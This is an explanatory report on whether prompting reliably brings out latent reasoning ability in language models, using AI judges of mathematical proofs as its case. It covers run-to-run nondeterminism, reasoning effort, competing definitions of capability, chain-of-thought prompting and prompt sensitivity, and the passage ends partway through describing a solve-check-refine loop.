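# Can prompting reliably bring out the reasoning ability a model has? The case of checking mathematical proofs

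## What is the question, and what does it mean for a model to check a proof?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and ordinary use doesn't change them. People direct a model with written instructions, called prompts, and the same model can do a task well with one prompt and badly with another. Researchers use the word elicitation for any method meant to bring out abilities a model already has. Prompting is the method that takes the fewest resources. Others include asking the same thing many times and training the model a little further.

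Checking mathematical proofs is a clear example. In April 2026, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues asked several models whether written solutions to competition problems were correct, in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* With ordinary prompts, a small model that anyone can download was clearly worse at this than frontier models, the strongest then available. With different prompts and the same weights, it did about as well as some of them.

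The first question is whether the small model could check these proofs all along. If it could, its poor score under ordinary prompts was partly due to the prompts. The second question is whether the better prompts also work reliably on new proofs and harder mathematics, or happened to suit the proofs the researchers tried them on.

### Prompts, repeated runs and reasoning effort

The plainest prompt that Naik and colleagues used gives the model a problem and a proposed solution and asks for an analysis ending in a verdict of correct or incorrect. Under this prompt, a solution counts as correct only if its logic is sound and its final answer is right. A model given this task is a proof judge. The prompt is also a typical default prompt, meaning a general-purpose instruction that an evaluator or user would give without tuning it to the model or its failures. Another prompt in the same study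 tells the model to grade strictly, to play someone who knows little mathematics, and never to fill gaps in the proof. Neither prompt's instructions mention the particular proof, so any difference in the verdicts comes from how the model checks it.

The same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and that a setting called temperature controls this process. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, and the output should repeat exactly.

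In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same request, even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City, and the texts diverged further from there. They differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When they fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

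These small disturbances matter most when the next token is uncertain. In four models, *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found them significant for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. A proof judge may write thousands of tokens before its verdict, and one different word early on can lead it to examine a different step of the proof.

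Those thousands of tokens are the model's written reasoning, and many current models have a reasoning-effort setting that governs how much of it they produce. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that Naik and colleagues tested, the setting is a keyword in the prompt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its scores on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with numerical answers: 56.3% at low effort, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high. That is a spread of almost 40 points from the same weights. ("Small" is relative here, by the way. The model has about 117 billion parameters, though it uses only about 5 billion of them for each token and fits on a single large graphics card.)

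More effort does not help on every task. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raised OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on 89 command-line tasks. The model solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved. They ran each task only once per setting, and a smaller experiment with repeated runs suggested that chance could account for such reversals. Anyone comparing two prompts has to keep the effort setting the same and run each prompt more than once.

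### Hidden ability and dependable ability

"The model can do it" can mean at least two things, and evidence for one may not support the other.

A latent ability is an ability that a model's fixed weights can support under some practical prompt or procedure, whether or not it appears by default. This asks for rather little. Suppose an evaluator tries fifty prompts on a flawed proof, and under one of them the model points to the real mistake and explains it. That is some evidence of a latent ability to find such mistakes. The word "practical" does some work here, since a prompt that spelled out the mistake would make almost any model look capable. (What it takes to have an ability that one is not showing is an old question in philosophy, and the definition does not settle it.)

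The fifty prompts are not much help to someone with a new proof, who cannot know which one to use. An ability is reliably elicited if a single stated procedure, fixed in advance, brings it out on most new cases and on repeated runs. The procedure may be elaborate, such as a dozen prompts and a rule for combining the verdicts, as long as nobody adjusts it after seeing the answers.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a default prompt and its score under the best procedure found within a stated budget. A judge that scores 70% by default and 80% under the best procedure has a gap of ten points. Without the budget, the figure means little, because a longer search may find a better prompt and twelve runs use more compute than one. A measured gap of zero is also weak evidence that prompting can't help, because the search may have missed a prompt that would have worked.

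### Prose proofs and machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose, mixing ordinary language with symbols. They leave routine steps to the reader, relying on shared conventions about what needs to be stated. Whether an omitted step is routine or a real gap is partly a matter of judgment.

A formal proof, by contrast, states every step in a language precise enough for a program to check. Lean and Coq are two systems for writing such proofs, and each has a core program, the kernel, that accepts or rejects them. As *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) points out, a language model predicts likely text and does not enforce logic, so its proofs can look convincing and still fail the kernel's check.

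In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released no readable paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified the result a day later. At about the same time, another mathematician's 940-page prose draft on the same problem appeared online. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can't process prose, so people had to read the draft, and within hours readers using AI models were reporting problems in it.

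Machine checking still requires some judgment. Torres lists four things the Lean check had to establish: that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem, that it does not exploit a bug in the kernel, and that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the informal one. The last is a question of meaning, and mistakes can occur even in elementary cases. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes two formal versions of a textbook exercise that a benchmark had labelled faithful to the original. Both are false when n is 0, a case the benchmark's reference version excludes.

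Naik and colleagues note that automatic translation of proofs into Lean still struggles with the breadth and ambiguity of prose. The models of 2025 also found it much harder to write formal proofs than prose ones. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found that the best specialised formal model they considered solved under 19% of a set of undergraduate competition problems, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct prose proofs for almost 83% of the sample they graded. Formal methods have improved a lot since, but most proofs that people and models write are still in prose, so a person or a model has to read them.

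### Why prose proofs need judges

The most obvious need for models that check proofs is in grading, which takes experts a lot of time. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking competition proofs still depends mainly on experts. For their corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all former contestants at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level, who took four weeks to grade 5,062 proofs. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of these and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently at rate p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which puts p at about 5%. So a small share of the human verdicts that researchers use to score models is wrong.

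Judges also help choose among several attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem in a hard set, and its ordinary success rate was 26%. When the same model compared the proofs in pairs and kept the winner, the rate rose to 47%.

Proof checking also matters for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. If the answer is a number, a simple program can assign the reward. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) observe that models often reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and that a reliable proof judge could supply a reward for proofs. An unreliable judge would do harm, because each flawed proof it accepts trains the model to write more proofs like it.

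Checking a proof is difficult because the checker does not know in advance whether there is a mistake to find, and a flawed proof can be plausible at every step. People often assume that checking is easier than proving, since the checker only has to follow an idea that the prover had to find. If that is right, a model too weak to solve a problem might still grade the solutions, and small, cheap models would be good enough judges. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two skills in eleven models on the same 31 doctoral-level problems. Skill at proving was a poor guide to overall skill at checking. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order. The skills do overlap, however, as skill at proving was much more closely correlated with skill at rejecting flawed proofs (0.78).

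### Four measures of a proof judge

A judge can go wrong by accepting a flawed proof or by rejecting a correct one. The missed-error rate is the share of flawed proofs that it accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct proofs that it rejects. Suppose a judge reads 100 proofs of each kind:

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flawed proofs | 40 | 60 |
| 100 correct proofs | 92 | 8 |

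Its missed-error rate is 40% and its false-alarm rate is 8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Here it is (92% + 60%) / 2 = 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The averaging keeps a lopsided collection from inflating a judge's score. If 900 out of 1,000 proofs are flawed, a judge that rejects everything without reading gets 90% of its verdicts right, but its balanced accuracy is still 50%. However, balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. A judge with the two error rates swapped, missing 8% of errors and raising false alarms on 40% of correct proofs, would also score 76%, though it would be very different to work with. Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure how far a user can trust an acceptance. In the table, 92 of the 132 accepted proofs are correct, or 70%. In the collection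 with 900 flawed proofs, the same judge would accept 360 flawed proofs and 92 correct ones, so only about 20% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

Papers differ on which class counts as "positive". Naik and colleagues call accepting a flawed proof a false negative, as does *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), but Kong and colleagues call the same mistake a false positive. A reader who carries a "false positive rate" from one paper to another can therefore get the finding backwards. From here on, this report uses "missed-error rate" and "false-alarm rate" instead, which mean the same thing whichever class is positive.

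The remaining measure, self-consistency, is the share of proofs on which repeated runs of the same judge all give the same verdict. Naik and colleagues use three runs, and adding more would make it harder for all of them to agree.

Self-consistency does not measure accuracy. A judge that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent, but its balanced accuracy is no better than a coin flip's. If the judge in the table accepts the same 40 flawed proofs and rejects the same 8 correct ones on every run, its self-consistency is 100%, even though it is wrong about those 48 proofs every time. A second judge could have the same error rates but make its mistakes at random, with a 40% chance of accepting each flawed proof and an 8% chance of rejecting each correct one on each run. Its balanced accuracy would also be 76%, but its self-consistency would be only about 53%.

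These cases have quite different implications for hidden ability. With the erratic judge, a user could run the same prompt three times and reject any proof that fails even once. Missed errors would drop to about 6%, false alarms would rise to about 22%, and balanced accuracy would rise to about 86%. With the steady judge, the extra runs would change nothing. If its weights can support catching the 40 flawed proofs it accepts, showing that will take a different prompt or procedure.

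## When can a model be said to have an ability it does not show?

A proof judge that accepts the same flawed proof on every run may be unable to find the mistake, or it may be able to but fail to do so. Psychologists and linguists face the same uncertainty about people. Following a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky made in 1965, they separate competence (what someone is able to do) from performance (what the person does on a particular occasion). For example, a student can do well on a test without competence by cheating, or know the material but do badly because of panic.

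### Failing in spite of competence

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. Conditions are fair if nothing interferes with the mechanisms behind the ability. This definition of competence avoids the dispute over whether a machine knows anything, which many definitions invite by equating competence with internal knowledge.

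Millière and Rathkopf criticize researchers for concluding from a language model's failures that it lacks competence, although few people would conclude the same about the panicking student. Something other than a lack of the tested ability may have caused the failure. They call such causes auxiliary factors and describe three kinds.

A test may require a skill besides the one it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, an experimenter can ask it which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The experimenter can also skip the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found in 2024 that comparing probabilities often gives better results. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from tracking grammar, and some models are worse at answering the question.

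A model may also fail to show an ability because it gets too little computation at run time. Millière and Rathkopf ran a model that refines its internal state a set number of times before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big, with the word for that thing missing. With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. A low reasoning-effort setting can similarly limit a proof judge.

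Finally, one mechanism inside a network can interfere with another. Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. During training, a network forms a general circuit that works for any numbers, but answers it memorised earlier keep interfering with its results on new sums until further training removes them. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the network's competence is not simply fragile, because researchers can isolate the general circuit from the process that interferes with it, so the competent mechanism exists even when something suppresses its output.

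That reply is convincing for a small network whose internal workings someone has analyzed. But Naik and colleagues, who studied proof checking in a model as large as gpt-oss-120b, had only the model's written output to go on. From output alone, it can be hard to tell which demands are auxiliary. In one failure they describe, the model invented a justification that was missing from a proof and then accepted the proof. Perhaps a habit of filling gaps interfered with a sound ability to check proofs. Or perhaps noticing missing justifications is a large part of that ability, and the model was bad at it. Researchers have had the same kind of dispute over analogy puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took models' lower scores on these puzzles as a sign of weak analogical reasoning, while Taylor Webb and colleagues attributed them to the counting that the puzzles require.

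Millière and Rathkopf make a good case against inferring from failure alone that a model lacks a competence. To show that the model has the competence, we still need an account of what it is to have an ability.

### What "trying" means for a model

A natural account is that a model can do something if, under some conditions, it does it reliably across a range of cases. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think most people who build and test models work with this idea, but that it credits models with abilities they lack. For example, a model given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" can give the right answer without adding the numbers. An evaluator could get the right answer to every sum this way by working it out first and putting it in the prompt.

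A model can score well on a real test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that the language model BERT got much of its high score on a test of logical inference from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, borrowed from a philosophical debate about human abilities. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". In the full version, there must be some set of background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds at X across cases where its output is best explained by its being directed at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for the output having this explanation, and do not claim that models have intentions.

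One proposed behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the input. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters for the task, and otherwise stay the same. A model that is adding should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "23 + 34" becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". If the model is instructed to output 57, its answer stays the same when the numbers change, so it isn't trying to add. To test a proof judge, an evaluator might repair the flawed step and see whether the verdict changes from reject to accept, then rename the variables and see whether the verdict stays the same. A judge instructed to reject everything would fail this test because it would still reject the repaired proof.

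The test needs care with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a judge misses a mistake and accepts the proof, and then accepts the repaired version too. Its verdict did not respond to a relevant change, so on a literal reading it wasn't trying. Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards such outputs before working out the success rate, and the judge could look excellent because its misses had dropped out of the count. One remedy is to insert a blatant error as well. If the judge rejects that version, it was checking, and its acceptance of the original is a genuine miss. (Harding and Sharadin offer their test as only one way of making "trying" precise, and they advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of cases.)

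Whether a model has an ability it does not show depends largely on what an evaluator may change when testing it. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and does not lose the ability in a badly lit room. They identify a language model with the function its weights compute, so the prompt, the temperature, the rule for picking tokens and any hidden instructions from the company are conditions of the test, like the lighting in Kevin's room. In their view, retraining the weights produces a different model, though they accept that a very small amount of training can give indirect evidence about the original.

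Comparing two models on the same prompt can be unfair, because the prompt may suit one of them better. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions in which it does best, provided that it is trying to do the task under those conditions. HELM, a large benchmark from 2022, deliberately used the same prompts for every model, on the grounds that prompts are part of how users behave. That policy suits a buyer who will write one prompt and leave it unchanged. But for deciding which model has more ability, Harding and Sharadin are right. If researchers search for good prompts for a small model, they should do the same for the frontier model before they call the two equal.

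Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a problem with their account. If safety training made it impossible for any prompt to get a model to attempt hate speech, it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the action be practically available to the model, which they measure by the probability of the outputs that would count as doing it.

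### Ability within a budget

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a language model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget. The definition includes a budget because a model gives nearly every possible text some probability above zero, so asking what it could produce in principle would exclude almost nothing.

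Li and Liu picture a model's possible behaviours as a landscape. Behaviours in basins appear under ordinary sampling. Those in tails are rare but appear with enough samples. Behaviours behind barriers require a series of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling seldom completes. A final group has no probability at all under the model. Li and Liu call it elicitation when training makes a tail behaviour common, however much the score rises. They call it capability creation when the set of reachable behaviours grows, for example through search, tools or new information.

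The boundaries depend on the base model, the sampling method, the compute budget and the signal used to distinguish good outputs from bad ones. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea, with no single way to measure it. Earlier definitions were also loose. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper on OpenAI's model Codex, counted a "possibly latent" capacity as an ability if some technique could bring it out without adding anything new. Codex wrote buggier code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, and the paper took its better code under clean prompts as evidence of what it could do. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues defined a model as capable of a task if prompting or light training could get it to perform well quickly compared with learning the task from scratch. They called this definition provisional.

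Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call a problem feasible for a model if at least 12.5% of its attempts succeed, or one in eight on average. They count the model as incapable if the rate is below about 2.3%, because a model with a higher rate would be unlikely to fail 128 times in a row. Problems in between are transitional. They also show that a model can be capable of every step in a solution but still incapable of completing it. If a solution takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the chain in 0.3⁵ of its attempts, or about 0.24%. At 70% per step, the figure is 17%.

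A bar of 12.5% makes sense for problems with many possible answers, but it is useless for a bare verdict of correct or incorrect, which a coin flip gets right half the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of crediting a model with a problem if any of many attempts succeeds. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, an untuned model eventually produced the right answer to every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. With two possible answers, at least one of ten coin flips is right 99.9% of the time.

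One proposed measure is the share of problems that a model solves at or above a stated success rate. A model that is right half the time on every problem has the same 50% average as one that is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. But if the required success rate is 80%, the first model scores 0% on this measure and the second scores 50%.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use an average over many questions and prompts. They count a model as having a capability if the average is well above a baseline and rewording the prompts slightly doesn't affect it much. This prevents a single lucky prompt from being enough to establish a capability, but it doesn't show whether the successes are spread evenly across the questions or concentrated on a few easy ones.

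### Four flawed proofs and three prompts

The accounts lead to different conclusions in a small invented example where one model judges four flawed proofs under three prompts. Each figure is the share of runs in which the model both rejects the proof and names the real mistake. Counting rejections alone would give a perfect score to a model that rejected every proof.

| Flaw in the proof | Default prompt | "Check each step" | "List the cases" |
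|---|---|---|---|
| Division by a number that may be zero | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Inequality multiplied by a negative number | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Missing case | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| Theorem used where it does not apply | 0% | 4% | 0% |

In Li and Liu's account, whether a model has an ability depends on how many runs it is allowed. With the prompt "Check each step", the model rarely catches the misused theorem. Five runs would catch it at least once with a probability of 18%, and a hundred runs with a probability of 98%. But somebody has to recognise which of the hundred runs is right. A researcher can do that with an answer key, while a user checking a new proof has only the conflicting reports.

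By Wang and colleagues' cut-offs, under the default prompt the model is capable on one proof, transitional on another and incapable on two. Balasubramanian and colleagues' average is 29%. A judge would rarely name the right mistake by luck, so this may well count as an ability if it survives rewording, even though the model fails in most runs. Millière and Rathkopf would point out that the 10% for the bad inequality under the default prompt is weak evidence about competence, given the 90% in the next column. They would have to suspend judgment about the misused theorem.

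On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model cannot reliably find mistakes across the four proofs under any of these prompts. It does seem to have narrower abilities, such as spotting missing cases.

For every proof in this table, some prompt works at least occasionally, but no single prompt works for every proof. People easily confuse having a working prompt for each proof with having one prompt that works for all of them, and only the second gives a user a method. Someone who always picked the best prompt for each proof would catch the mistake in 66% of runs on average, compared with 36% for the best single prompt. But choosing that prompt requires knowing what kind of mistake the proof contains, which is most of what the user wanted to find out.

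There are legitimate ways to turn the scattered successes into a method. A rule could choose the prompt from visible features of the proof, such as whether it argues by cases. Or the user could run all three prompts and reject the proof if any run reports a mistake. If the runs are independent, this would catch 68% of the mistakes in the table. False alarms would also rise, as they do with repeated runs of one prompt. If each prompt had a 10% false alarm rate, the combined rate would be 27% for three prompts and 72% for twelve. Such a combination might also no longer count as a test of the model. Harding and Sharadin say that very complex arrangements of model calls amount to a new model, but they don't say how complex an arrangement must be. A fixed vote among runs of one model seems much too simple to qualify.

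Naik and colleagues' experiment gives a real example of the gap between the two statements. They told an AI coding agent to keep revising a set of prompts for gpt-oss-120b until each of 140 flawed proofs had at least one prompt under which the model found the real mistake. The search ended with 12 prompts that together covered all but three of the proofs. The strictest prompt, Extreme Skeptic, caught 108 on its own.

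The 137 is less impressive than it looks. If each of twelve prompts had only a 30% chance of exposing the mistake in any given proof, independently of the others, at least one prompt would succeed on about 138 of the 140 proofs. Extreme Skeptic clearly did much better than 30%, so luck doesn't fully explain the result. Still, the 137 is evidence of latent ability, and almost no evidence about whether prompting can elicit that ability reliably. Naik and colleagues needed a second search, for a fixed set of prompts and a voting rule, to get a method a user could apply.

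### When the prompt does the work

A sceptic may doubt that the model has even a latent ability, because the prompt itself can supply the ability. The crudest such prompt spells out the mistake, but prompts can also steer a model without containing anything that looks like an answer. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that adding at most four tokens of text could sometimes turn one of a model's least likely next tokens into its most likely one. A verdict is only a word or two long, so finding a prompt that produces the right verdict on some proof gives very little evidence that the model can check proofs.

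Naik and colleagues took two precautions against this. They asked for general prompts that did not refer to particular proofs. A short prompt that works on many unseen proofs can't contain all their answers. They also counted a success only if the mistake the judge named matched an annotation of the real one. Another model, GPT-5 mini, wrote the annotations using a correct solution and a grading guide, and the researchers checked 15 of them.

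One prompt that works for every case could still contain the procedure. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single fixed Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt depends on the function but stays the same for every input. It encodes a program in a simple machine language, and the Transformer carries out the program step by step in its written output. Qiu and colleagues designed this Transformer by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so the theorem does not describe any trained model. But it shows that finding one prompt that works for every case is not enough to establish that the ability is in the weights.

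This example passes Harding and Sharadin's test. The Transformer's output changes when the input numbers change and is right every time, so by their definition it can already do everything computable. Li and Liu's view gives a stronger reason to reject the example, because they count new information as changing what a model can reach, and a program is new information. But they were writing about training, and if their rule also covers prompts, it may rule out too much, since "look for missing cases" is information as well. Millière and Rathkopf's fair conditions remove obstacles, and supplying a program goes well beyond that. Balasubramanian and colleagues would probably not credit the model with the ability, because a program tends to break when a few symbols change, whereas an ordinary instruction still works when reworded.

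None of these accounts gives a sharp line, and there may not be one. But an evaluator can ask how much of the work of checking a new proof the prompt leaves to the judge. An instruction to list the cases tells the judge where to look, but the judge still has to work out which case the proof leaves out. If the prompt also states the theorem that the proof misuses, it supplies some of the mathematics.

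Giving the same prompts to a different model helps separate the prompts' contribution from the model's. With the twelve prompts from Naik and colleagues' search, the open model Qwen3.5-35B flagged only 90 of the 140 flawed proofs. The search had fitted the prompts to gpt-oss-120b, which may explain part of the difference. But both models received the same instructions, so some of what gpt-oss-120b needed to flag 137 must have come from the model itself.

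## What has prompting drawn out of models in other reasoning tasks?

The best-known case of a prompt bringing out reasoning comes from school arithmetic. In the early 2020s, researchers commonly showed a model a few questions with their answers, then asked a new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added to each example the reasoning that led to its answer. The model then wrote out its own reasoning for the new question. The added reasoning raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

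Those scores appear in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, where Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) also showed that the examples were not necessary. Starting the answer of OpenAI's InstructGPT with "Let's think step by step" raised its score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The sentence gives no help with any particular problem, so the model's weights must already have supported the extra correct answers. This is good evidence of a latent ability, but the prompt did not bring it out reliably, since the model still failed on about six problems in ten.

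Wei and colleagues found that the same prompts helped only models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than before. The gains also depended on the task. The step-by-step sentence lowered InstructGPT's score on one common-sense test from 68.8% to 64.6%. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 papers that found substantial gains on mathematical and symbolic tasks and little or no gain on many others.

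### Why written steps help

A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it writes intermediate results before answering, it does more computation and can use those results in its answer.

Extra text seems to help only when it contains steps that the answer can build on. Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before the answer, matching the length of the equation needed to solve the problem, and scores stayed about the same as with no dots. Scores also stayed about the same when the reasoning came after the answer.

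*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when a model gives its answer before its working. Asked how much water was in a mixture of two fruit drinks, Llama 3.1 8B first answered 16 litres, which is wrong. Its working then reached the correct answer, 15 litres, but it continued with further confused steps and ended by confirming 16.

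### Models that reason without being asked

Since OpenAI released its model o1 in 2024, developers have trained many models to write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. In some of these models, as *AlphaOne* (2025) describes, a special marker ends the reasoning and the answer follows. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards encourages long reasoning, including searching among approaches and backtracking from bad ones. (Whether such training adds ability or only makes existing ability appear by default is a separate question.)

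An instruction to reason has less to add when a model already does so. The effect shows even in smaller models from 2024 that do not have a separate reasoning stage, because their training included many worked solutions. Pushkin and colleagues tested three of them on GSM8K:

| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best score with worked examples from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
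| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The sentence added about two points to the scores of the two models with more training in mathematical reasoning, and 14 to Llama's. Worked examples, the original form of the method, lowered the first two models' scores. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style and format of the examples distracts a model from the problem. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found no benefit from adding worked examples to a step-by-step instruction for Qwen2.5 models, but attributes this to the models mostly ignoring the examples.

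The evidence is mixed. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) tested models that had received the newer kind of training and found that step-by-step prompts still improved their scores in most cases. The amount of improvement depended on the size of the model and the difficulty of the problems. A single worked example gave the best results.

A small gain from a step-by-step prompt can mean that written reasoning does not help much, or that the model was already reasoning without being asked to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, November 2026) separated these explanations by comparing step-by-step answers with two kinds of direct answer. In the first, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the second, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens,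 which left no room for reasoning.

With its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max scored only 2.7 points higher on 398 competition problems when prompted to work step by step than when asked for the answer alone. The gain over its forced answers was 16.0 points. When asked for the answer alone, the model wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the problems, and all the long answers sampled from its responses to mathematics questions contained reasoning.

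Ariel and colleagues also tested 29 open-weight models. With no instruction about showing their working, the models answered every GSM8K problem at length. Told not to show any working under any circumstances, they still did so a third of the time. (Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, as some long answers merely restated the question.)

So the instruction to think step by step has lost much of its value, although the reasoning it was meant to produce still helps. An evaluator who gave PaLM a default prompt in 2022 would have missed most of what it could do on GSM8K. Many current models already reason with the default prompt, which shrinks this part of the elicitation gap. Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers.

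### Harmless changes of wording

If rephrasing a prompt can change a score a lot, an apparent improvement from a new prompt may be luck. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reports that small changes in prompting and evaluation can produce very different results from the same model. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored.

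One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve versions of the prompt that differed in wording and answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, a program first scored the open model Gemma-2 by taking the option with the highest probability as its answer. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model instead read what Gemma-2 wrote and decided whether it matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

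Pushkin and colleagues report an even starker case. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer after four hash signs, as in the dataset's own solutions. It scored 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to give its final answer as a single number. The model could solve most of the problems under that prompt, but it rarely used the format the program expected.

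Better scoring does not remove all the sensitivity. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was either right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt on 68% of the MATH questions. Gemma-2 was equally consistent on 52% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues present these as high rates of agreement, but on nearly half of the GPQA questions, changing the prompt changed whether the answer was right. Gains on some questions cancel losses on others, so the average barely moves. A stable average is good enough for ranking models, but it gives little assurance to someone checking a single proof.

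Some changes of wording also affect whether a model reasons before it answers. Ariel and colleagues found that switching between two ordinary prompt templates seldom changed which of two models gained more from step-by-step reasoning. But rewording the sentence that asked for the final answer reversed the order for 13% of model pairs on GSM8K, because it changed how often the models reasoned. When the researchers made the models answer directly, the same rewordings reversed the order for only 1% of pairs.

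The proof-checking prompts that Naik and colleagues compared also differ in substance, so Hua and colleagues' result is no reason to dismiss the measured differences between them as artefacts of scoring.

### A loop of solving, checking and correcting

A hard proof can need more reasoning than a model can do in one call. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model of 2025, could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, found that the model almost always reached this limit on its first attempt at an International Mathematical Olympiad problem, and that the resulting solutions were mostly poor.

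They built a loop in which the same model plays every part:

1. The model writes a solution, under a prompt that puts rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. In a new call, with a new allowance of reasoning, it reviews and improves the solution.
3. A checking prompt has it go through the solution step by step and list every problem, without trying to fix anything. It must label each one a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be true but the argument for it is incomplete.
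4. An optional call removes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution using the list, and the loop returns to the checking step.

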